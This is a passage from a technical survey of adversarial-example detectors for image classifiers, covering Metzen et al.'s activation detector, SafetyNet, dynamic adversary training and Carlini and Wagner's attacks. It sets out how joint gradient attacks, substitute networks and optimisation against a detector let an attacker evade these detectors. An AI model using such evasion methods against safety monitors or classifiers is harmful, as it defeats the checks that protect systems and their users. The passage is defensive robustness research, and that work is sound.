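Nobody examined which features this detector used, but the simplest interpretation is that it learned to recognize the noise that a particular attack leaves in the pixels. FGSM and its targeted version leave the same kind of noise, differing only in its signs, while JSMA leaves a few large changes. *When Not to Classify* (2017), which tested both FGSM and JSMA on CIFAR-10, describes the FGSM changes as imperceptible, while JSMA left extra white pixels and salt-and-pepper noise. A detector that had learned to recognize faint noise across the whole image would not necessarily react to a few bright specks.

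The blank background of MNIST images probably helped too, as it may have helped the outlier class. Carlini and Wagner traced the success of a different detector to the border pixels, which are nearly always zero in real digits but slightly positive in adversarial ones. That detector did not distinguish real from adversarial images on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border. Gong and colleagues' detector could have used the same difference on MNIST, but it must have used something else on photographs.

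A separate detector could examine the relation between neighboring pixels. Steganography hides a message in an image by slightly changing its pixels, and steganalysis tries to detect those changes. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) applied steganalysis to adversarial examples, following a remark by Goodfellow and colleagues that they are a kind of accidental steganography. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018), Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues built a detector that uses neither a neural network nor the classifier it protects. It predicts each pixel as half the sum of the four pixels directly above, below and beside it, minus a quarter of the sum of the four diagonal ones. It then averages the differences between actual and predicted values over the image, giving less weight to areas that vary a lot, and flags the image if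 the result exceeds the highest score among 50,000 clean training images.

On MNIST images altered by PGD, this filter caught none at ε = 0.05, 52.9% at 0.10, 98.2% at 0.15 and all of them from 0.20 upward, with no false alarms in the tests. Gong and colleagues' detector had a similar cutoff, at a much smaller ε and on different images. Any detector that compares the strength of a trace with a threshold would have such a cutoff, and training only on clean images and images altered at ε = 0.03 does little to push the threshold close to the clean ones.

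The trace also depends on the network under attack. When Schöttle and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained classifier, the filter caught only 0.9% of the images at ε = 0.20 and 4.7% at 0.30. Those perturbations changed neighboring pixels more uniformly. If a pixel and all its neighbors become brighter by the same amount, the predicted value rises with the actual one and no gap appears, so the filter can miss even a large perturbation.

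Schöttle and colleagues point out that a steganographer chooses which pixels to change so that the result resembles an untouched image, whereas FGSM and JSMA change pixels based only on the effect on the label. Nothing in either attack limits the traces it leaves, which helps explain why the early detectors did so well.

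## A detector network attached to a classifier's inner layers

A small pixel perturbation must grow as it passes through a classifier's layers to change the final label. A detector that takes the classifier's activations as input might therefore detect the perturbation more easily than one that takes only pixels. Metzen and colleagues built such a detector in February 2017, two months before Gong and colleagues released theirs, and tested it mostly against fixed attacks.

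### The classifier and its branch

For CIFAR-10, the classifier was a 32-layer residual network (ResNet), in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The network starts with one convolutional layer, followed by three groups of five blocks. The first group produces 16 feature maps (grids of activations, one per learned filter) at the image's full 32×32 resolution. The second produces 32 maps at 16×16, and the third produces 64 maps at 8×8. A final layer computes ten class scores from the averages of the 64 maps. This network labeled 91.3% of clean test images correctly.

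Metzen and colleagues tried attaching the detector at five places. AD(0) is the input image, AD(1) is the output of the first convolutional layer, and AD(2), AD(3) and AD(4) follow the first, second and third groups of blocks. The detector is a plain convolutional network with layers of 96, 192 and 192 feature maps, followed by a layer with two maps, whose averages give the scores for "clean" and "adversarial". Two pooling layers in between shrink the maps, but the detector has only one at AD(3) and none at AD(4) because the maps there are already small.

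They describe the detector as relatively small. It is shallow, but its layer sizes imply about 510,000 weights at AD(2), slightly more than the classifier's roughly 460,000. This defense therefore roughly doubled the number of weights to train and store on CIFAR-10.

They froze the classifier and trained the detector with cross-entropy loss for 20 epochs on 45,000 clean images and an adversarial copy of each. They computed the copies once, before training, and trained separate detectors for different attacks and perturbation sizes.

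### Results on CIFAR-10

The attacks were FGSM, DeepFool in its L2 and L-infinity versions, and the basic iterative method with ten steps. Metzen and colleagues also wrote an L2 version of the iterative method. Each step of this version moves the image a distance of 20 along the gradient, on the 0–255 pixel scale, and the attack then shortens the total change to ε if it is longer. They used values of ε from 20 to 80. Spread evenly over the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image, a change of length ε alters each value by 0.36 to 1.44.

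The detectors could pick up these perturbations even though all of them were invisible to people. Detectability was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. An attacker who raises ε therefore fools the classifier more often but also gets caught more often. FGSM gave the attacker the worst trade-off between fooling the classifier and avoiding detection, DeepFool gave the best, and the iterative method was in between. The L2 attacks were slightly harder to detect than the L-infinity ones for the same drop in accuracy.

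Detectability is the detector's accuracy on equal numbers of clean and altered images. Metzen and colleagues do not report the rates of false positives and missed detections separately. A detector with 80% detectability could flag 20% of clean images and miss 20% of altered ones, or flag 1% of clean images and miss 39% of altered ones. Detectability also counts altered images that the classifier still labeled correctly, so the detection rate for successful attacks could be higher or lower.

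### Why the attachment point matters

To compare the five positions, Metzen and colleagues set each attack's ε to the smallest value that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. The detector at AD(2) worked best against FGSM and the iterative attacks. They point out that by this layer the classifier has extracted more abstract features but has not yet lost spatial resolution. A detector at AD(0) reads only pixels, as Gong and colleagues' detector does, so its lower score is evidence that reading activations helps, at least against these attacks.

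AD(4) worked best against DeepFool. Metzen and colleagues do not explain why, but a likely reason is that DeepFool's minimal changes leave little noise in the pixels or early layers but put the image almost on the boundary between two classes. That should be easiest to recognize in the activations from which the classifier computes its scores. A detector that relied on this would also tend to flag clean images that are hard to classify.

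The CIFAR-10 results somewhat overstate how well a detector would work in practice, because its position was chosen to suit the attack. The results come from AD(4) for DeepFool and AD(2) for all other attacks, but a defender who doesn't know which attack is coming can't make that choice. Running a detector at each position would cover more attacks but also produce more false alarms.

### Larger photographs

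Metzen and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, including palace, joystick, bee and dugong, with 10,000 training images and 500 test images. Limiting the number of classes saved computation and avoided very similar classes, which would have made the attacker's job too easy. The classifier was VGG16, a widely used network already trained on ImageNet, and they kept only its outputs for the ten classes. They attached a detector after the fourth pooling layer. It had five convolutional layers of 196 feature maps each, a design they did not tune.

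Detectability was 85% or more for all attacks except the iterative L2 attack at ε = 400, where the detector did no better than chance. Spread evenly over a 224×224 color image, a perturbation of that size changes each color value by about one unit, so it might have been too faint to detect.

A detector can fail to learn from small perturbations even when they leave a detectable trace. Metzen and colleagues trained one detector on images perturbed at ε = 400, and it failed to find the trace. Another, trained on the same attack at ε = 1200, detected the ε = 400 images with 78% accuracy, though it had never seen perturbations that small. They suspected that the optimizer had got stuck when training the first detector. Gong and colleagues' pixel detector also failed in some training runs but not in others. A low score for a detector of this kind can therefore mean that training failed, and a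 defender might do better by starting training with large perturbations and gradually shrinking them.

### Which detectors carried over

Except for the 78% result, these detectors did poorly on perturbations smaller than those they had trained on, as did Gong and colleagues' pixel detector. Using activations instead of pixels as input therefore does not remove that weakness.

The ImageNet experiment gives the most complete results across different attacks. Each row of the table shows a detector trained on one attack, and the columns give its accuracy on each of the five attacks.

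| Trained on | FGSM | Iterative L-infinity | Iterative L2 | DeepFool L2 | DeepFool L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| Iterative L-infinity | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| Iterative L2 | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool L2 | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool L-infinity | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

The test set had only 500 images and their altered copies, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the large differences are clear enough. A detector trained on FGSM scored 61% on the L2 version of DeepFool, where guessing gives 50%. A detector trained on the L-infinity version of DeepFool never scored below 81%. It did as well on FGSM and the iterative L-infinity attack as the detectors trained on those attacks.

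Metzen and colleagues concluded that detectors generalize best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. The ImageNet results mostly fit this rule, but the CIFAR-10 results fit it only in part. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on the iterative attacks worked on the weaker FGSM, and detectors trained on FGSM failed on the iterative attacks, as the rule predicts. Contrary to the rule, detectors trained on DeepFool, the strongest attack, did not generalize well to the others, and detectors trained on the weaker iterative attacks worked relatively well on DeepFool.

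The detectors' attachment point may explain the difference between the datasets. On CIFAR-10, the DeepFool detectors were attached at AD(4), a worse position than AD(2) for catching FGSM and the iterative attacks, whereas on ImageNet all the detectors were attached at the same layer. Metzen and colleagues did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a defender who trained a detector on the strongest attack in the hope of covering them all would have succeeded on ImageNet but failed on CIFAR-10.

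### Why the perturbations were detectable

Metzen and colleagues base their explanation on Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries, which lie so close to the data that moving an image slightly toward one changes its label. On this account, a detector only has to recognize images that have moved away from the data toward one of these boundaries. It could learn where the boundaries lie from the adversarial examples in its training set.

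The explanation also assumes that an attack produces perturbations in a consistent way. Many different perturbations can fool a classifier on the same image, and if an attack produced an arbitrary one each time, a detector of limited size could not learn a pattern that holds for new images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found "universal" perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on most images, which hinted at some regularity, but they had also found many such patterns with little in common. Metzen and colleagues argue that the perturbations from the attacks they tested must be regular, because otherwise their detectors could not have worked on new images. Whether a detector trained on one attack also works on another would then depend on whether the two attacks produce similar perturbations.

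The data support the part about regularity, almost by definition. They are much weaker evidence for tilted boundaries, because no experiment measured how far the altered images lay from the data or in which direction. The detectors might instead have learned patterns specific to each algorithm, such as FGSM's equal-sized changes to nearly every color value. The poor transfer from FGSM to DeepFool fits this explanation better, since both attacks push images across nearby boundaries and a detector that recognized such movement should have caught both. However, the good transfer from DeepFool on ImageNet fits the boundary explanation better. Like Gong and colleagues' experiments, these had no random-noise control to help separate the two explanations.

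The regularity the detector relies on belongs to the attack and may not hold for adversarial examples in general. Metzen and colleagues suggested that attackers could add randomness to make their perturbations less regular and so harder to detect. An attacker who knows the detector can also optimize against it. When Metzen and colleagues attacked the classifier and a fixed detector together, the detector's performance fell close to chance. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector and confirmed 99% detection of FGSM and JSMA, then evaded it completely.

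### SafetyNet: hiding the gradient

A convolutional detector is easy to attack this way because its output changes smoothly with its input, so an attacker can follow its gradient. In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) tried to remove that gradient. They hypothesized that adversarial examples produce unfamiliar activation patterns in a classifier's late layers, and built their detector on this idea in two steps.

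SafetyNet first discretizes the activations. The units in these layers are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. SafetyNet compares each unit's output with one or more thresholds and records only the number of the interval it falls in, so a layer's activations become a string of whole numbers, which is binary if there is only one threshold. A tiny change to a pixel usually moves no unit across a threshold, so the string stays the same and the attacker can't tell from it which way to change the pixel.

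The second step compares this code c with codes stored from training, using a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function:

f(c) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b

Here cᵢ is a stored code, yᵢ its label (clean or adversarial), αᵢ its weight and b a constant. The width σ controls how quickly a stored code's influence falls with distance. For binary codes, the squared distance is the number of units that differ. With σ = 1, a stored code that differs in two units keeps 37% of its weight, and one that differs in 20 units keeps about 0.005%. The function is almost flat except very close to the stored codes, so even an attacker who could get past the thresholds would have little gradient to follow.

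Lu and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with a 32-layer ResNet and on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with VGG19. Against the fixed attack it was trained on, it performed about as well as Metzen and colleagues' detector, even though discretizing discards most of the information in the activations. When trained on an iterative L-infinity attack, it generalized to other attacks more reliably than Metzen and colleagues' detector did. Lu and colleagues think that discretizing removes subtle features that would interfere with detection. This is plausible, because some of the detectors that read continuous activations generalized poorly.

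The system also applies a second test, because some images that only just cross a class boundary got past the SVM. It divides the second-highest class probability by the highest and rejects the input if the ratio exceeds a limit. For example, a picture with a 60% probability of being a dog and 15% of being a cat has a ratio of 0.25. The limit was 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet. The test rejected 7.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 11% of clean ImageNet images, which is a high rate of false rejections for honest users.

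### The claim about adaptive attacks

Lu and colleagues claimed that SafetyNet resists attackers who try to fool the classifier and the detector together, even with access to the system's internals. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that their adaptive attacks made the classifier mislabel without triggering the detector.

| Defense | L0 | L2 | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNet's SVM | 19.7% | 18.7% | 6.9% | 22.0% |
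| SafetyNet's SVM with ratio rule | 9.9% | 7.3% | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| Detector network | 20.7% | 12.3% | 1.9% | 96.2% |
| Detector network with ratio rule | 19.7% | 11.6% | 1.2% | 35.4% |

The detector network is of the type Metzen and colleagues proposed. Without the ratio rule, it did better than the SVM against the L2 and FGSM attacks but far worse against DeepFool. On ImageNet, the SVM did better against every attack, but an adaptive L0 attack still succeeded on 25% of images without the ratio rule and 23% with it.

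The attacks behind these figures were weak. The classifier still labeled 70% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly under the L2 attack on the SVM and 75% under FGSM, whether or not the SVM flagged them. The classifier has no protection of its own, and a good attack can fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on almost any image. Most of the attacks' failures therefore occurred because they could not fool the classifier and evade the SVM at the same time, and a better optimizer might have done both.

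The ratio rule had an even easier test. The share of misclassified images is identical with and without it, which means that Lu and colleagues ran each attack against the classifier and detector and then applied the rule to the finished images. DeepFool leaves the top two probabilities nearly equal, so the rule was bound to catch most of its images, and it rejected 95.5% of them on ImageNet. An attacker who knew about the rule would keep changing the image until the wrong class was much more probable than any other. Lu and colleagues expected the SVM to catch such images, because they had found that high-confidence adversarial examples have more abnormal activations, but these figures do not come from an attack aimed at both the SVM and the rule.

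They also applied SafetyNet to SceneProof, their own task, in which a network checks a photograph against a depth map to decide whether it shows a real scene. The attacker could change only the depth map. They replaced each threshold with a smooth curve and widened σ to give the attack a usable gradient. The attack got fake scenes accepted as real 16.3% of the time against SafetyNet with a single SVM, compared with 26.3% against a detector network and 32.8% against the bare classifier. SafetyNet with a single SVM accepted 9.7% of fakes even without an attack. SafetyNet was the most robust, but the attack optimized a smoothed approximation of the real detector, and a poor approximation would make any defense look stronger than it is.

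Lu and colleagues also sketched a proof that the attacker's problem is intractable. An attacker might pick a code that the SVM accepts and look for an adversarial image that produces it. The images that produce a given code can form several disconnected regions, so the search is not convex, and no method is guaranteed to solve it efficiently. But attacking an ordinary neural network is not a convex problem either, and gradient descent routinely solves it. The attacker can also use any code that the SVM accepts, which is much easier than producing one chosen in advance.

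### An independent test

Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, attacked SafetyNet without using its gradients. Lu and colleagues had not published their code, so Hashemi and colleagues built their own version on MNIST. Its classifier was 99.15% accurate. They sorted the activations of the classifier's first fully connected layer into four bins and trained the SVM on adversarial examples from the C&W attack. The SVM's detection accuracy was 95.15%. They kept the ratio rule with its limit of 0.25.

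Their attacker can submit images and see the classifier's logits and the detector's output, but has no parameters and doesn't know which layer the detector reads. The attack works as follows:

1. Add random noise of various strengths to the images to be attacked, submit them, and record the outputs.
2. Train substitute classifiers to reproduce the logits, and a substitute detector to reproduce the detector's scores directly from pixels.
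3. Run gradient descent with the C&W loss against the substitutes, which are ordinary networks with useful gradients.
4. After each step, check the image against the real system, and keep it if it gets a wrong label, satisfies the ratio rule and passes the detector.

The attack on SafetyNet succeeded on 98 of 100 images, with an average L2 change of 3.37, equivalent to turning about 11 pixels from black to white. The same method needed an average change of 1.57 on an ordinary MNIST classifier, so SafetyNet may have forced the attacker to make larger changes.

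Lu and colleagues had also tried attacking SceneProof through substitute networks, with much less success. Their substitutes were separate networks for the same task, whereas Hashemi and colleagues fitted theirs to the defended system's responses to noisy copies of the images they wanted to alter. Training on these copies teaches the substitute which directions weaken the correct class, even where the real detector's gradient is zero.

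The test was limited because it used MNIST, whereas Lu and colleagues had worked with photographs, and because Hashemi and colleagues had to guess how to set the thresholds, which *SafetyNet* does not specify. The attacker also needs to see the detector's scores, which a real system could keep internal. But SafetyNet was supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to its internals, and this attacker had less access. Despite this result, *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) still describes SafetyNet as relatively robust to attacks that also target the detector.

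## Training the detector against an attacker who knows it

SafetyNet was meant to leave the attacker without a usable gradient. Metzen and colleagues had earlier instead used a detector with ordinary gradients, written an attack that follows those gradients, and trained the detector on that attack. They call this attacker, who has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector, a dynamic adversary.

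### Two gradients in one step

The attack combines two costs. J_cls(x, y) is the classifier's cost for the correct label y, and raising it leads to misclassification. J_det(x) = −log p_adv is the detector's cost when the right answer is "adversarial", and raising it lowers p_adv. The attacker wants both to be high and so maximizes

(1 − σ) · J_cls(x, y) + σ · J_det(x)

where σ is a weight between 0 and 1. At σ = 0 this is a fixed attack that ignores the detector. At σ = 1 it ignores the classifier.

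To carry this out, Metzen and colleagues changed the step of the basic iterative method:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip{ xₙ + α · [ (1 − σ) · sign(∇J_cls(xₙ, y)) + σ · sign(∇J_det(xₙ)) ] }

As before, Clip keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The step size α is 0.25 on the 0–255 scale, a quarter of its value for fixed attacks.

The rule takes the sign of each gradient before mixing them, so it does not exactly follow the gradient of the weighted cost. The advantage is that σ alone sets the balance between the two networks, even if one network's gradient is a thousand times larger than the other's. In an ordinary sum, the larger gradient would dominate.

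### One pixel at σ = 0.3

Take a pixel with a value of 120, and suppose that brightening it raises the classifier's cost, so the classifier's sign is +1.

If brightening the pixel also raises the detector's loss, both signs are positive. The bracket is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, the step is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, and the pixel moves to 120.25.

If brightening the pixel lowers the detector's loss, the two signs are opposite. The bracketed term is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the step is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, and the pixel moves to 120.10.

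So at σ = 0.3 the pixel moves in the classifier's direction whether or not the two gradients agree in sign, and the detector's gradient only changes the size of the step. When the signs are opposed, the step is 0.25 × (1 − 2σ), which shrinks to 0.05 at σ = 0.4 and to zero at σ = 0.5. Above 0.5 the step changes sign, and the pixel moves in the detector's direction wherever the two disagree.

Metzen and colleagues found the small step size essential but did not explain why. Clipping is probably part of the reason. With a budget of 1 and α = 1, a pixel would reach its limit in one step if the classifier's and detector's gradients had the same sign there, and in three steps if they had opposite signs. If the signs never changed, every pixel would end at its limit in the classifier's direction, and the detector's gradient would not affect the final image. With α = 0.25, these pixels take four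 and ten steps. Because the attack recomputes both gradients at every step, it can then adjust to sign changes before the pixels reach their limits.

### The ordinarily trained detector collapses

Metzen and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1, the smallest budget they had used for fixed attacks, and varied σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. An attacker with σ near 1 can get past the detector by barely changing the image, without causing a misclassification. They therefore measured the detector's accuracy only on clean images and on attacks that did cause a misclassification.

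The detector trained on fixed attacks performed close to chance against an attacker who knew it at σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4, while the classifier's accuracy was below 30%. Detectability had stayed above 80% under fixed attacks that harmed the classifier as much.

The drop in accuracy comes entirely from missed attacks, since the attack cannot affect the false positive rate. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, 50% accuracy means the detector flags both at the same rate. If it wrongly flags 5% of clean images, it catches only 5% of attacks.

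The step sizes suggest why the attack worked best at these two values. At σ = 0.1 or 0.2, a pixel with opposed signs reaches the limit of 1 in five to seven steps, so the result is close to a fixed attack. At σ = 0.3 it takes ten steps, and at 0.4, twenty. If the joint attack ran for ten steps, as the fixed one did, these pixels would stay below the limit for all or nearly all of the attack. From σ = 0.5 upward they stop or reverse, which makes it harder to change the label. Metzen and colleagues don't explain the result, so this is only a plausible account.

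The attack also takes little computation, since each step needs only one more gradient than a fixed attack. Unlike Gong and colleagues' second-round attack, it starts from the clean image and targets both the classifier and the detector throughout.

### Dynamic adversary training

Metzen and colleagues' remedy borrows from adversarial training, in which Goodfellow and colleagues had recomputed adversarial examples against the current classifier as it learned. Here the classifier is already trained and its weights stay frozen. Only the detector learns:

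1. Take a mini-batch of clean training images.
2. Select each image for alteration with probability 0.5.
3. Draw σ at random from between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. Run the joint attack on the selected images, using the frozen classifier and the detector as it is at that moment.
5. Label the altered images 1 and the others 0, and update the detector to reduce its cross-entropy loss.
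6. Repeat with the next mini-batch, computing new attacks against the updated detector.

Ordinary training used one fixed perturbation of each image, but here the perturbation differs each time the image is used because the detector's gradient has changed. Drawing σ at random keeps the detector from learning to resist only one balance between fooling the classifier and evading the detector. Half the draws are above 0.5, where the attack mainly aims to evade the detector and may leave the label unchanged. Metzen and colleagues removed images whose label didn't change from the test, but they don't describe doing so in training.

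This kind of training might not converge, because the attacks change as the detector learns to catch them, and the detector may then forget how to catch the old ones. Metzen and colleagues acknowledged this risk but found that training converged stably without careful tuning.

The main drawback is the added computation. Altering 45,000 images once with a ten-step attack takes 450,000 steps. If hardening also lasts 20 epochs and uses ten steps per attack, it takes about 4.5 million steps, each requiring two gradients.

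The hardened detector's detectability was above 70% for every value of σ tested. Later work reused parts of this method. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) also generated attacks with probability 0.5 during training, and *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) also trains detectors adversarially. In *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023), the detection rate similarly fell to 50.67% under an attack refined against the detector, then rose to 95.74% after five epochs of training on new attacks.

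### What 70% accuracy could mean

Here too, Metzen and colleagues do not give separate detection and false positive rates. An accuracy of 70% on a balanced test set means that the detection rate is 40 percentage points above the false positive rate, but many pairs of rates have that difference. The table shows four such pairs and the results each would give for a system that receives 1,000 clean inputs and 10 adversarial ones.

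| False positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Attacks caught, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41% | 10 | 4.1 |
| 5% | 45% | 50 | 4.5 |
| 15% | 55% | 150 | 5.5 |
| 30% | 70% | 300 | 7 |

None of these would protect a system well. A detector with few false alarms would miss more than half the attacks, while one that caught 70% would reject nearly a third of legitimate inputs. Even the highest false positive rates in this range are realistic. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector with ordinary training, their best version caught 81% of fixed C&W attacks at a false positive rate of 28%, or 76.5% accuracy.

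Metzen and colleagues also do not say whether they rebalanced the test set after excluding unsuccessful attacks, which makes the detector's accuracy uncertain evidence. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. If an attack with a high σ fooled the classifier on only 2,000 of them, then without rebalancing, a detector that flagged nothing would be right on 10,000 of 12,000 inputs, or 83%, so a score above 70% would not show that the detector works. This matters less at low σ. If an attack fools the classifier on at least 7,000 images, flagging nothing scores at most 59%, so 70% would be evidence of some detection.

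An attacker with both networks can also try all eleven values of σ on an image in private and submit whichever version works. If different images get through at different values, more will get through in total than at the best single value. Metzen and colleagues report results for each σ separately, so their results do not show how large this effect is.

They also report these results only for CIFAR-10 and a budget of ε = 1. Their ImageNet experiments used fixed attacks. A larger budget made fixed attacks easier to detect, but an attacker who follows the detector's gradient can use the larger budget to evade it. A hardened detector might therefore do worse at ε = 4 than at ε = 1.

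### The same attack in training and testing

Metzen and colleagues tested the hardened detector on new perturbations computed against it after training, which was a fairer test than using stored images. But they computed those perturbations with the same fairly crude update rule used in training.

The attack is weak because it ignores the size of the gradients. Suppose that brightening pixel A barely helps to fool the classifier but makes the detector much more likely to flag the image, while brightening pixel B helps a great deal against the classifier and makes detection only slightly more likely. The two gradients have opposite signs at both pixels, so at σ = 0.3 the attack brightens both by 0.10. This helps at B, but at A it raises the risk of detection for little gain against the classifier. An attack that used the size of the gradients could instead darken A and brighten B, which would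 work better against both networks within the same budget.

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) combines the two aims by making the gradients perpendicular to each other instead of using a weighted sum of losses. To a first approximation, a small step can then make progress against one network without undoing progress against the other. By contrast, when the two gradients have opposite signs at a pixel, the sign rule at σ = 0.3 moves that pixel in the direction that helps the detector.

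The attack was crude, but it still brought the ordinarily trained detector close to chance, and a better attack would only confirm that result. The hardened detector's 70% is an upper bound on its robustness at this budget. The choice of attack can make a very large difference, as it did when Lu and colleagues ran joint attacks on a detector network of this type, though they do not report hardening it.

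### Fewer weak spots, or weak spots that are harder to find

Metzen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the hardened detector was harder to fool. Inputs in some regions around an image fool the classifier, and those in a small part of these regions also fool the detector. Hardening might shrink that part. It might also make the regions where inputs fool the detector more irregular, and so harder to reach with an attack based on gradient descent.

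Only the first would be real robustness. If the regions are still there but gradients no longer lead to them, an attacker can find them another way. Researchers call this gradient masking, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes it as an incomplete defense. Training can produce misleading gradients even if nobody intended it to. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), gradient masking is one of the most common reasons why a defense appears effective and is later broken.

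Adversarial training of classifiers has a known version of this problem. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that training on a single-step attack such as FGSM can reach its lowest loss in at least two ways. The classifier may become robust to every perturbation within the budget, or it may become a function that the attack approximates badly, so the attack produces poor adversarial examples. The second outcome occurred in practice. Even undefended models easily classified the "adversarial" images computed on such classifiers.

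Dynamic adversary training can have the same problem, because the detector's loss falls either when it gets better at recognizing evasive images or when the attack gets worse at producing them. Metzen and colleagues' attack takes several steps and recomputes its gradients each time, so it should be harder to weaken in this way than FGSM, but the risk remains.

Several checks could have helped to separate the two explanations. One could compute attacks on the hardened detector and test them on the ordinarily trained one. If the ordinary detector caught them easily, hardening had probably made the attack less effective. One could also attack the hardened detector without using its gradients, as Hashemi and colleagues later did to SafetyNet with substitute networks. If many more images got through, the detector had weak spots that gradient-based attacks had missed. A third check is to plot the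 detector's loss around an image. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* did this for a different defense and found a surface so full of spikes and local minima that plain gradient descent was unlikely to succeed. Metzen and colleagues report none of these checks, and Carlini and Wagner attacked the ordinarily trained detector, so their result does not settle the matter either.

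### A detector that failed after 25 rounds

A later experiment shows that repeated training against an adaptive attack can fail even when the test uses the same attack. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) studied a small detector on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The detector's only inputs were the classifier's logits for the image and its average logits over noisy copies of that image.

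After training on "mimicry" images, whose logits the attacker had matched to the average logits of genuine images from the target class, the detector caught 62.7% of new mimicry images at a false positive rate of 5%. An adaptive attack then combined the mimicry loss, weighted 0.25, with the detector's loss, weighted 0.75. Detection fell to 1.7%, and every image fooled the classifier.

To harden the detector, researchers attacked it and retrained it 25 times, each time with 1,000 new adaptive examples and 1,000 clean images. It then caught 83.1% of mimicry images but only 2.9% of new adaptive ones. It also flagged 5% of clean images, so it was less likely to flag a new adaptive image than a clean one.

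Hosseini and colleagues concluded that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. That conclusion does not directly apply to Metzen and colleagues' detector, which takes thousands of activations as input instead of 20 numbers, faced an eighth of the budget, and trained on new attacks in every mini-batch. Compared with this failure, a score above 70% on new attacks is a real but modest success. But success against one attack can reveal little about a detector's strength against others, since the detector that caught 83.1% of the mimicry images had almost no defense against an attack aimed at itself.

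## The 2017 attack that defeated all three detectors

The outlier class and the two detector networks had been tested mainly against FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and the basic iterative method. In May 2017, three months after the first of these defenses appeared, Carlini and Wagner rebuilt all three and attacked them with the C&W method. They ran similar tests on seven other detection schemes and bypassed all ten.

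### How they tested each defense

Carlini and Wagner tested each defense against a zero-knowledge attacker, then a perfect-knowledge one, and finally a limited-knowledge one. This order saves work because better-informed attackers can reuse any zero-knowledge attack that succeeds, and if an attacker who knows the parameters fails, one who doesn't will fail too. The limited-knowledge test therefore matters mainly for a defense that stops the zero-knowledge attacker but not the perfect-knowledge one.

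They set a demanding standard for calling a defense broken. They assumed that the defender would accept a false positive rate of 50% and aimed to bring the detection rate down to 50% as well, which is no better than chance. In practice, a defender would probably need a false positive rate well below 1%, and an attacker might be satisfied with fooling the system much less than half the time.

The attack was the L2 version of C&W, usually with a chosen target class. It keeps each pixel of the adversarial image between 0 and 1 without clipping by writing the pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w instead. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays in range for any value of w.

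Their MNIST classifier was 99.4% accurate. For CIFAR-10 they copied the residual network that Metzen and colleagues had used and reached 91.5%, almost the same as the original. They left out ImageNet because it is easier to attack, so a defense that fails on MNIST and CIFAR-10 is unlikely to do better there. Flipping the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to change an ImageNet classification, whereas CIFAR-10 takes about three times as much distortion and MNIST about ten times.

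### A stronger attack that ignores the detector

Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for the outlier-class defense, so they rebuilt it from the paper and confirmed that it detected nearly 100% of FGSM and JSMA images. They then trained both this defense and the pixel detector of Gong and colleagues on C&W images, which filled the outlier class, and tested both on new C&W images made from the MNIST test set. They computed these test images against the undefended classifier, without adapting them to either defense.

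Both defenses worked well on MNIST. The outlier class caught 98.5% of the attacks, and half of the rest still got the correct label, so fewer than one attack in a hundred succeeded. The pixel detector caught 98%. After training only on untargeted attacks, both could detect targeted ones, whatever the target. Training only on low-confidence adversarial examples was also enough to detect high-confidence ones. This second result fits the earlier finding that detectors generalize from small perturbations to larger ones, because high-confidence errors generally require larger perturbations.

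They report that the attacks on these two defenses did better only on CIFAR-10. The blank borders of MNIST images may explain part of the difference, since the top two rows of pixels are black in 99.9% of them.

Carlini and Wagner used CIFAR-10 to test the detector that reads activations. It did badly against the C&W attack even when the attacker made no attempt to evade it. Their rebuilt version caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM and JSMA, in line with the original results. They then retrained it on the nearest C&W adversarial example to each training image. Their best detector caught 81% of new C&W images and wrongly flagged 28% of clean ones. In a system that receives 1,000 clean inputs and 10 adversarial ones, it would raise about 280 false alarms and catch eight attacks, so only one alarm in 36 would be real.

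Poor training may partly explain the detector's poor score. Carlini and Wagner found it very hard to train and sensitive to its settings, much as Metzen and colleagues had found that one of their ImageNet detectors learned nothing from small perturbations. But they tried several optimizers, initializations and hyperparameters, then a larger detector, more regularization, other attachment points, and a group of detectors attached at different layers, and none of these worked substantially better. They had first attached the detector at the first group of residual blocks, whereas DeepFool, which also looks for minimal changes, had been easiest to detect at a later layer. Since other attachment points didn't help substantially, that choice probably doesn't explain the poor score.

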